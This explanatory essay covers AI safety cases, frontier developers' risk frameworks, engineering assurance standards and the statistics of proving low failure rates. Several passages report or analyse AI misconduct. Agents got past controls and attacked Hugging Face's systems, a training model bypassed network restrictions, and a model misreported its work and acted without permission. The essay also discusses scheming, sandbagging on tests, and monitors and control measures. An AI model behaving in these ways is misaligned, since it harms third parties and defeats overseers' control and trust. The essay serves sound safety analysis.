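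Companies wrote all three frameworks voluntarily, but laws now cover part of this work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company assesses and reduces risk for models that fall under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act.

### How a competitor's release changes the requirement

Developers often assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools already make possible. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2 in 1,000 people who attempt some dangerous project succeed with a search engine and textbooks, and 3 in 1,000 would succeed with a new model. The marginal risk is 1 in 1,000. If a competitor has already released a model that gives the same help, releasing the new one adds no marginal risk, even though the public still faces the higher rate of 3 in 1,000.

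This is a sensible way to compare the effects of releasing and withholding one model, but it can hide a gradual rise in risk. If ten releases each help one more person in 10,000 to succeed, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the releases add 1 in 1,000. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons partly guards against this by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, so new models do not raise the baseline.

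OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and its February change made a pause depend on how far ahead of them it was. Google DeepMind presents its stronger protections as recommendations to the industry because it says some of them do little good if only one company adopts them.

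The FAA's rules have no counterpart to these clauses. A manufacturer would not be allowed to use weaker brakes just because a rival had started selling aircraft without any. One reason is that the regulator can stop the rival, which no AI developer can do. Given that, the clauses are rational for each company individually, but they let the least careful developer influence how much protection the others provide.

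### A worked example: Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card that describes the tests they ran and the results. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-6.2, for example, cover tests of whether agents get round explicit restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive or unauthorised actions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. These results alone do not establish whether the risk is low enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) connects such evidence to a judgement about risk.

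In one part of the report, Anthropic assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. The assessment focuses on Mythos 5, then one of the company's most capable models, and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic builds its argument from eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it already knows about would do little expected harm, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model turned out to be misaligned only in certain situations.

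The most demanding claim is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Nobody can directly observe the absence of an unknown fault, so Anthropic supports the claim with four kinds of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It judges that each kind makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

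Combining evidence in this way is legitimate, but only to the extent that one flaw would not spoil several pieces of it. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 5 chance of being misaligned. An aligned model passes two behavioural tests every time, while a misaligned one passes each of them 1 time in 4. If the tests are independent, the chance that a model is misaligned after it passes both is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.25 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.8} \approx 1.5\%.$$

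If a misaligned model passes one test because it recognises that it is being tested, it may pass the second for the same reason. In that case the second test adds nothing, and the chance that a model that passes both is misaligned is $0.05/0.85$, or about 5.9%. This is the same problem as a common-cause failure in a chemical plant. Anthropic lists it among the report's limitations, noting that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. It also acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

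OpenAI's post of 3 December contains some evidence on how much this awareness distorts results. Models that often reasoned about what a tester wanted respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. The tests therefore helped to rank models, although they were an unreliable guide to how often a given model would misbehave. The study compared responses to warnings, and a model with something to hide might behave differently.

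Anthropic's argument is structured much like a safety case. It has explicit claims and evidence, a list of weaknesses and an overall assessment, and a reader can dispute each step. Unlike in the engineers' version, its main claims use words such as "unlikely" where an aircraft maker would have a target to meet. Anthropic also had its own AI model, Claude, review the assessment, which may catch mistakes but is not independent review.

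### What changed after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company's agents got past its controls and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The harm came from an unreleased model, at a stage that was supposed to be safe, which exposed a gap in the method of tying most safeguards to release. OpenAI's framework required protection during development only for models at the Critical level, and the company had not yet classified any model as Critical.

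According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy next. It held back its largest planned run for longer, to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It also extended automatic monitoring to more of its models' tool use, which adds about 20% to the computing used for the monitored work. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

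OpenAI also began to replace its safety rules, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) says the company considers the original framework, written largely in December 2023, out of date for models that can hack autonomously. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which applied the framework, in July, but OpenAI said the team remained.

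A method that relies on learning from incidents also needs people to report them. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public. In September the company promised regular reports and published six, but cautioned that they don't indicate how often such incidents occur.

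On 20 September a research model in training bypassed OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During the halt, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. For now, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

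OpenAI's guidelines cover the quality of training data, containment of the model and live monitoring, and call for tamper-proof records of what agents do. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply to reinforcement learning but not to internal or external deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, welcomed the proposals, which include written dissents and approval by named senior staff, but doubted that together they would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also quoted a sharper objection from Sean Heelan, who thought OpenAI was assuming that its training must go ahead and that it would try to minimize incidents. Heelan wanted the company to train only if it could guarantee that it would not interfere with other people's systems, which is close to what a safety engineer would ask.

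The clearest case of test results stopping a release came on the same day, when OpenAI abandoned plans to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model it had released less than a month earlier. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was more often dishonest about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

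Neither fault belongs to the three areas of dangerous capability that the 2025 framework tracks. OpenAI held the model back because of how it behaved, and it judged that behaviour against the previous model. This comparison can show that a model has got worse, but it can't show that a model is safe, because the previous one may not have been safe enough. It's also unclear how much OpenAI gave up by holding the model back. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will drop a product that is both less safe and less useful, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a model that customers badly wanted.

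By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages (research, use by employees and release to others) and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next one. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. As access to a model widens, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. Because the reviews come before the harm they are meant to prevent, OpenAI is closer to the engineers' position than it was in 2025. But the reviewers still work for OpenAI, and the company decides whether the combined protections are sufficient.

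Outsiders are beginning to see more of the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models, data and staff. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to examine whether training has encouraged models to work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these arrangements fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

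Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next generation of models from November to January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. He said that no incident or specific concern had prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted to improve its security and its alignment standards first. The company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans a policy on the pace of development, to supplement policies on releasing dangerous models.

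### Are developers lowering the standards they borrow?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, would see much of this as little more than borrowed language. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They argue that these groups have taken terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from engineering and changed the meanings so much that they can appear to comply with an established standard without meeting one. Their main concern is military use, where a commander or procurement office might assume the terms still have their engineering meanings.

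Khlaaf and West object that AI developers estimate the risk of their own products and also decide how much of it is acceptable. Their argument draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr separated the scientific question of how large a risk is from the public question of how much risk to accept, and he thought that in a democracy the technologist's role ended with the first. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people per year, roughly equal to the risks of everyday life. That limit is far from strict, since it would permit 34,000 deaths a year in a population of 340 million, but because it was stated, others could debate and tighten it.

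They also reject an arms race with China as an excuse, since Starr worked on his methods during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. They do not accept average human performance as the standard for a safety-critical AI system, because AI fails differently from people and less predictably.

Developers can answer part of this criticism well. They can't have lowered a general threshold for AI, because none existed, and Khlaaf and West acknowledge that societies have yet to agree on one. Safety engineers also rely less on numbers than the criticism may suggest, since aviation regulators accept software without a measured failure rate. OpenAI said that its safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation, so it probably wasn't trying to pass them off as equivalent. A traditional safety case may even suit a training run better than a public release, because the developer controls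 the environment and knows what the model is there to do.

The reply fails where a threshold does exist. Weapons and reactor control systems have established limits, and a company that installs a language model in one can't remove those limits by calling the model general-purpose. The comparison with aviation software is also limited, because aircraft programmers trace each line of code to a requirement and nobody can do that for a model's parameters. Khlaaf and West's argument is weaker on motives. Their paper predates the halts and delays of 2026, in which developers lost time and money, and which don't fit a simple account of companies putting speed above everything else. But their central complaint still holds, because in each case the company chose the standard, judged its own evidence and decided when to resume.

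## The middle position: adapt safety cases and standards to machine learning

The third group would keep the safety case but change the evidence that goes into it, because nobody can write a full specification for a learned model. Many of its members are safety engineers who now work on AI. They have made more progress with small models inside machines, such as the model that reads road signs in a self-driving car, than with general-purpose models.

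### AMLAS: justifying the data as well as the model

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a University of York method for building the safety case for one learned component. The training examples serve as the specification, so engineers who follow AMLAS have to justify them as carefully as they would a written specification. They work alongside the developers through six stages, and a bad result at one stage can send them back to an earlier one. The York team uses a road sign detector to show what evidence the stages produce. The figures below are invented.

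The work starts with scoping, in which engineers use the hazard analysis for the whole car to work out how the detector could contribute to an accident. For example, the car may enter a junction at speed if the detector misses a stop sign, or stop on a motorway if it applies an exit-lane sign to the main carriageway. Scoping produces a description of the car and the roads it will use, and a list of safety requirements for the detector, such as recognising a stop sign early enough for the car to brake.

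Next, the engineers translate those requirements into terms that a machine learning developer can measure, such as recognising the sign from 40 metres away. The evidence is a review or simulation showing that a detector that met these terms would keep the car safe. A single accuracy figure would not be enough. Suppose that the camera takes ten pictures of each sign as the car approaches, and the detector misses the sign in one picture out of five. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the sign in all ten is

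$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001,$$

or one in 10 million. But if snow covers half the sign, the detector may miss it every time. The engineers therefore also need requirements for snow, glare and damaged signs.

At the data stage, the team specifies which signs, distances and weather the pictures must include and how accurate the labels must be. They record why those choices are sufficient, how they collected the pictures and whether the collection meets the specification. During model learning, the developers log the model type and settings they chose and their own test results. For verification, the engineers test the model on new pictures and keep a record showing that the developers never had access to them. In the last stage, deployment, the team installs the detector in the car, tests it with the real camera, and logs its errors to check that the rest of the system can tolerate them.

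If a car later misses a snow-covered sign, an investigator can use these records to find out whether the requirements omitted snow, the data lacked it, or the model failed to learn it. This makes the records much more useful than an average score. But AMLAS, like DO-178C for aircraft software, does not by itself establish a failure rate. Paterson and colleagues also designed it mainly for traditional models that learn from labelled examples, not for large language models. Engineers must be able to define a correct output, which is easy for a stop sign but nearly impossible for every request someone might type into a chatbot.

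### What the newer standards add

IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly to advise against using it to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Three newer documents give engineers more guidance.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 and issued in a third edition in 2023, covers self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. It requires the maker to write a safety case and lists many topics the case must address. It leaves the choice of techniques to the maker and sets no acceptable failure rate. The maker must also choose indicators that would reveal, once the product is in use, that an assumption in the case was wrong.

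ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, connects AI to the older functional safety standards. It sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can assure Class I with existing standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers know of other methods that could fill the gap. They know of no adequate methods for Class III. The report also covers how much a safety function depends on the AI, since an error matters less if a conventional system can still stop the machine. As a technical report, it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. ISO and IEC began work on a follow-up technical specification, TS 22440.

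ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, serves a similar purpose for road vehicles. Carmakers already had ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the automotive version of IEC 61508. The new document also covers errors made by learned components, with guidance on managing data sets, building the safety argument and monitoring the vehicle after sale. It is a provisional publication with an initial life of three years under ISO's rules, so ISO must extend, replace or withdraw it by the end of 2027.

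None of these documents shows how to assure the safety of a model without a defined purpose. UL 4600 and PAS 8800 are written for a product whose maker can say where it will operate. Placing a large language model in Class III of TR 5469 means only that no accepted method exists for it.

### Why general-purpose models are harder

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who helped develop the modern safety case, divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, decide what the system must do, look for hazards, set safety requirements, and check that those requirements deal with every hazard. They then specify how the system will work, build and verify it, and assemble the overall case.

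Machine learning makes a system hard to specify and verify, because nobody understands in detail how a learned component works. A general-purpose model also undermines the earlier steps of identifying hazards and setting requirements, because its developer doesn't know where customers will use it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents involving modern aircraft have come from requirements that missed a hazard, never from a failure to verify the software against its requirements. On that record, the earlier steps matter most, and they are the ones the developer of a general-purpose model is least able to carry out.

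They think AI assurance may address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for those risks, or fail to explain its conclusions to the public. As an example of the first problem, they criticise the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul for concentrating on catastrophes caused by malicious users. A mediocre system that millions of people rely on could erode the quality of their work and their trust in institutions without any malicious user. They also think red-teaming and random testing give "very low confidence", because testers see only the model's inputs and outputs.

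Bloomfield and Rushby propose to make up for the missing context by analysing representative applications in detail. Nuclear engineers do something similar when they design a reactor to withstand the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it may be difficult to find a set of AI applications that covers enough of what could happen. Even an incomplete set would help the companies that build those products, though it would provide little evidence about a use nobody had thought of.

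### Kinds of evidence and their gaps

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies, collected in August 2025, and sorted the evidence in them into seven kinds. Each kind leaves something open:

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Testers attack a model for a month and record its harmful answers | How it responds to inputs that nobody tried |
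| Comparative | A new version makes no more errors than the old one | That the old version was safe enough |
| Model-based | A simulation combines estimated probabilities into a probability of harm | That the estimates and assumptions are right |
| Operational | Logs cover a year of ordinary use | That very rare failures won't happen, or that the next version will behave the same way |
| Mechanistic | Researchers trace a refusal to particular features inside the model | That no other mechanism can produce the harmful answer |
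| Expert-derived | Specialists estimate how likely an attack is to succeed | That their judgement is accurate for events they have never seen |
| Formal | A proof establishes that a program blocks all network access | That the installed system matches the one in the proof |

About 40 of the studies explicitly use empirical evidence, while only six explicitly use mechanistic evidence. Lee and colleagues also found that authors often claim a system is "no worse than" another without saying whether anyone had assured the other system. Many authors present test results but don't say how independent or recent the tests were, or how much of the system's use they covered. At most 10% of the studies connect their claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment, which is a serious gap because developers may update their systems every few weeks.

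Combining several kinds of evidence helps when their gaps differ. For example, a year of logs can reveal uses that testers missed. But if the tests and logs both come from English-speaking users, together they still provide little evidence of how the model behaves in Thai.

### A safety case for a coding agent

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on a general-purpose model. They invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories. The company wants to use a coding agent that runs on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the engineers who write the safety case and the manager who relies on it.

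Their top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The team counts harm over the whole life of the robots that contain the agent's code, so harm from a fault written in those three months could count even if it occurs years later.

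The team divides the limit among the sources of harm, much as engineers divide the target for an aircraft or a chemical tank. It allows 1 in 20,000 for people who misuse the agent, 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues an aim that RobotCorp does not share:

$$\frac{1}{20{,}000} + \frac{1}{40{,}000} + \frac{1}{40{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

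The team leaves misuse and mistakes to separate safety cases outside the project, so three-quarters of the permitted risk has no supporting argument yet. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' code or directly, for instance if the agent took company money to buy computing power. The team allots the full 1 in 40,000 to the robots' code, which leaves nothing for direct harm. It acknowledges that it hasn't settled this split, but as written, the numbers do not support the top claim.

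Three arguments support the claim about the robots' code: that the agent cannot scheme well enough, that physical limits on the robots would prevent harm, and that RobotCorp would catch harmful code before using it.

The argument about inability comes from a safety case that Google DeepMind wrote for its own use of the model. According to that case, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as a very capable person and have a basic awareness of its situation, including how people supervise it. The evidence consists of test tasks that stand in for real sabotage. An earlier review led by Barrett judged this evidence weak because the tasks were less realistic than real work, both abilities were measured with the same kind of test, and a model that recognised a test might do badly on purpose. Google DeepMind had also relied on supervision inside Google, which a customer does not get with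 the model. The reviewers took "severe harm" in Google DeepMind's case to mean losses above $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's limit. The team expects to drop this argument from future versions.

For physical protection, the team proposes limits that the agent's code cannot override and safety monitoring that does not depend on that code, but it has not yet provided evidence for these claims. The argument about checking code is more detailed. Google DeepMind had assumed that supervision would work about as well on an AI as on human employees, which no measurement could confirm or refute. The team instead claims that RobotCorp's checks would stop a minimum proportion of the harmful changes that testers deliberately insert. RobotCorp could measure this, but the team has not set the proportion and marks all the evidence as still to be gathered.

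A rough calculation shows how good these protections would have to be. Suppose that the agent makes one serious attempt to cause harm. If the code checks and the physical limits fail independently, and each fails 1 time in 200, the probability of harm is

$$\frac{1}{200} \times \frac{1}{200} = \frac{1}{40{,}000},$$

exactly the limit. Any common-cause failure would push the risk above it.

The team also lists 18 defeaters, or reasons why a claim might be false. Eleven concern the claim that the agent cannot scheme, four concern RobotCorp's controls, and three concern the case as a whole. For instance, the agent may act faster than staff can respond, and the parts of the code check may share a weakness. Nobody has explained where the figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from. Employees may also change how they work as they get used to the agent, and the team does not think more evidence can settle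 that doubt. When the team compared its case with British government guidance on disloyal employees, it found that it had left out some risks, such as the agent manipulating staff.

Because so much was unresolved, the team changed the question for the manager from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. A mistake in this decision would cost money but would not put a badly programmed robot beside a worker. Even this decision lacks some support, because nobody compared the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity.

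Barrett and colleagues also worry that AI tools can now produce a convincing safety case that nobody understands. They designed tests for the manager, such as planting an error in the case to see whether the manager finds it, but have not yet run them. The company is fictional and the people who developed the method also carried out the trial, so the trial gives no evidence that such cases prevent accidents. It did help the team see that its argument could not support deployment, something a polished report on the model's test scores might have hidden.

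### What frontier AI safety cases leave out

RobotCorp inherited a safety case about a finished model. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that AI safety researchers have generally started their safety cases too late. Ibrahim Habli also worked on AMLAS.

Feakins and colleagues point out that researchers justify safety cases for AI by citing their use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That reason holds only if the researchers also adopt the methods behind those cases. Instead, in much of their work, researchers check whether tests have found anything dangerous in a model that is ready to deploy. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which engineers test by firing birds into them. The engineers' confidence also comes from decisions they made throughout the engine's design. For an AI model, the equivalent case would start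 before training, with choices about what data to use and how to train, and would continue until the developer withdraws the model.

They also find hazard identification too narrow. Some researchers consider only catastrophes, which one influential paper puts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. In ordinary safety engineering, it would be a hazard from the start, with a severity that depends on where people use the model. Considering smaller harms is also practical, because engineers can learn what to fix from small failures, which are more common than catastrophes.

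For each hazard, they want developers to record how they tried to remove it, how they reduced what they couldn't remove, and who accepted the remaining risk. For example, a developer that can't remove all knowledge relevant to weapons from the training data could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add safeguards for the requests that still get through, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk. They warn that without this work during development, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision somebody has already made. The Nimrod's safety case failed in much this way.

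The criticism is convincing for safety cases written only at release, and some developers have begun to act on the same concern. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, for example, apply safety cases to training. But the alternative that Feakins and colleagues sketch is also incomplete. Their worked example takes its evidence from separate research papers and does not calculate the risk that remains after all the safeguards. They mention that OpenAI and Apollo Research used a new training method to reduce scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. A developer would need to know how those test results relate to real use before deciding.

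### Can a good argument make up for weak evidence?

A reader can learn very little from an argument even when it is logical. To illustrate statistical reasoning, Lee and colleagues describe an organisation that accepts risk scores up to 0.25, so it may deploy a new system that scores 0.18. The conclusion follows, but the example doesn't specify what the score measures or how uncertain it is.

Nor does adding more steps make the conclusion more certain. Suppose that a claim depends on ten premises and that engineers are 95% sure of each. If their doubts are independent, the probability that all ten premises are true is

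$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

If a safety case has ten premises, each 95% likely to be true, and no two would ever be false together, the probability that all ten are true is 50%. A manager who sees ten boxes marked "95%" might feel far more confident than that. Writing out the premises lets someone calculate this probability and see which premise most needs better evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want engineers to ask how much each piece of evidence should change their minds, and whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well. A red team's failure to find flaws is good evidence if the team usually finds them in such systems, but almost worthless if it would probably have missed them. Asking these questions can prevent overconfidence, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI testing still lacks theories that would take engineers "from something measured to something useful", such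 as from a test score to behaviour in a customer's factory.

Engineers who cannot show that a model is reliable can change the system by adding a guard, a simpler component that checks the model's output. For example, if a model recommends drug doses, a short program can block every dose above a fixed limit. Engineers can verify the program with established methods, and the claim that no patient gets more than the limit no longer depends on the model. The physical limits on RobotCorp's robots would work in the same way. A second AI model is a less dependable guard, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby expect adding a different model to improve safety but doubt that it adds as much to confidence.

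A guard needs a definition of danger that is simple enough to check. It can enforce a maximum speed for a robot arm or a maximum dose for a prescription, but no short program can recognise every piece of bad medical advice or every subtle fault in a robot's software. The model's own failure rate still matters for those harms, and anyone deploying it needs to find out how low a rate they can establish by testing.

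## Whether testing can show a very low failure rate

A tester can run a system many times and count the failures. If there are none, the failure rate may still be well above zero, because the tests may have been too few to hit a rare fault. The more tests the system completes without a failure, the lower the failure rate the results can support.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails each test with probability $p$ and that the tests are independent. It passes all $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1 in 100, the chance of 300 passes in a row is $0.99^{300}$, or just under 5%. A tester who sees 300 passes can therefore say that a failure rate of 1 in 100 or worse would produce such a run less than 1 time in 20. That makes 1 in 100 the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence. For any other rate, the tester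 needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

since $\ln 20$ is 2.996 and $-\ln(1-p)$ is almost equal to $p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three: $n$ tests without a failure support a rate of about $3/n$.

The 95% confidence level means that the method will wrongly pass a system with a failure rate of $p$ or higher at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular system is good enough, which also depends on how good such systems usually are. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra tests, with $4.6/p$ needed for 99% and $6.9/p$ for 99.9%. At 95% confidence, a tester who sees one failure needs $4.7/p$ tests in total to support the same rate, and one who sees two needs $6.3/p$. If engineers repair the fault, they have a different system, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

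For many safety functions these numbers are affordable. The shutdown system in the earlier example of a chemical tank could fail once in 200 demands, which takes 600 clean tests. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, one in a billion flight hours, takes

$$\frac{3}{10^{-9}} = 3 \text{ billion hours} \approx 342{,}000 \text{ years}.$$

With 1,000 copies running day and night, the test would last 342 years. Showing that a system should fail less than once in a given amount of use takes about three times that amount of use, whether the tester counts flight hours or road miles. Even a long service record with no failures falls short. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 60,000 hours without a catastrophic failure, their 60 million hours would support a rate of one failure per 20 million hours.

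### Two arguments from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered flight software with an allowed probability of failure of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

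Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could learn more from the bugs they find during testing. In an earlier experiment, other researchers had removed bugs from a program one at a time and measured how often each version failed. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and extended it to the failure rate that flight software needs. By that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure. The results for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data, which nobody could check.

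Writing the program twice and running both versions does not help much either. If each version fails on 1 input in 100,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 input in 10 billion. But confirming that rate directly would take about 30 billion tests, and Butler and Finelli found no argument for independence strong enough to replace the tests.

An exception is a system that receives one input a day and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input. It would need only about 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target. Few systems qualify, since those that receive few inputs tend to do more work on each one, and somebody also has to check whether every answer was right. A language model may be quick to test, but in use it answers so many requests that rare failures happen often.

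Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who studied software reliability in London, made a similar case in the same year. They asked what to expect of a program that has run for $t$ hours without failing when nothing else is known about it. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the program runs for another $s$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Its chance of running a billion more is about one in a million. Anyone who is confident after the test that the program will run a billion hours without failing must have been nearly as confident before the test began.

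Both arguments show that testing alone cannot establish that flight software meets the safety target, not that the software is unsafe. This is why aviation relies on development assurance instead.

### How prior evidence shortens the test

Engineers usually also know other things about a program, such as how carefully the developers worked and how earlier versions behaved. Bayesian methods include this knowledge as a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. The simplest priors act like extra test hours. Under the flat prior in the last calculation, the expected failure rate after $t$ hours without a failure is $1/t$ per hour, so an expected rate of one in a billion takes a billion hours. (The rule of three requires three times as many because it gives a 95% bound.) If the record of earlier versions counts as 900 million failure-free hours, the new version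 needs only 100 million. This reduction is justified only if the new version is like the old ones, which a short test can't confirm.

An engineer also rarely knows enough to specify a complete prior, which would include, for instance, how much more plausible a failure rate of 1 in 10 million is than 1 in 20 million. Littlewood, Strigini, Bloomfield and others therefore developed conservative Bayesian methods, in which the engineer states only one or two beliefs and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

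Take an engineer who believes with confidence $\theta$ that a program contains no dangerous error, and who makes no claim about how often it would fail otherwise. After $t$ clean hours, the most troublesome error is one that causes a failure about once in $t$ hours. A more frequent one would probably have appeared already, and a rarer one would do less damage. The average failure rate to expect is then at most

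$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta} \times \frac{1}{e\,t}, \qquad e \approx 2.718.$$

The test for an average rate of one in a billion hours becomes shorter as the prior confidence rises:

| Confidence before the test that there is no dangerous error | Clean hours needed | Time with one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 370 million | 42,000 years |
| 90% | 41 million | 4,700 years |
| 99% | 3.7 million | 420 years |
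| 99.9% | 370,000 | 42 years |

In the last row, 100 copies could finish the test in about five months. Rushby's calculation for aircraft software had to assume how often a faulty program would fail, but a test can now supply that figure. The 99.9% is still as hard to justify as before.

The value of testing also depends on what the engineer believes beforehand. Suppose the engineer is 99.9% confident only that the failure rate is below one in a billion, without saying how far below. The least favourable prior puts a good program's rate just under that limit and a bad program's just over it. Hours without a failure cannot distinguish the two, so the test does not raise the engineer's confidence above 99.9%. The method helps when there are grounds for thinking a program is practically perfect. An engineer might have such grounds for a short program that cuts power to a motor, but not for an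 image classifier that gets 5% of its test images wrong.

### From errors per image to failures per hour

An error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but the National Academies committee says that the safety engineering methods of IEC 61508 can achieve failure rates below one in a billion in critical subsystems. The committee considers this gap, between 95% and 99.99999999%, essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

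The second percentage has one nine too many, since it corresponds to one in 10 billion rather than one in a billion. A bigger problem is that the two rates may have different units. The 5% is a rate per image. The committee gives no unit for the one in a billion, but IEC 61508 uses dangerous failures per hour for functions in continuous use.

To convert one into the other, suppose that a car's camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If each wrong image were a dangerous failure, the car would have 1,800 of them an hour. To meet the target, the classifier could get no more than

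$$\frac{10^{-9}}{36{,}000} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-14}$$

of its images wrong, or 1 in 36 trillion. On this reckoning the gap is far wider than the committee suggests.

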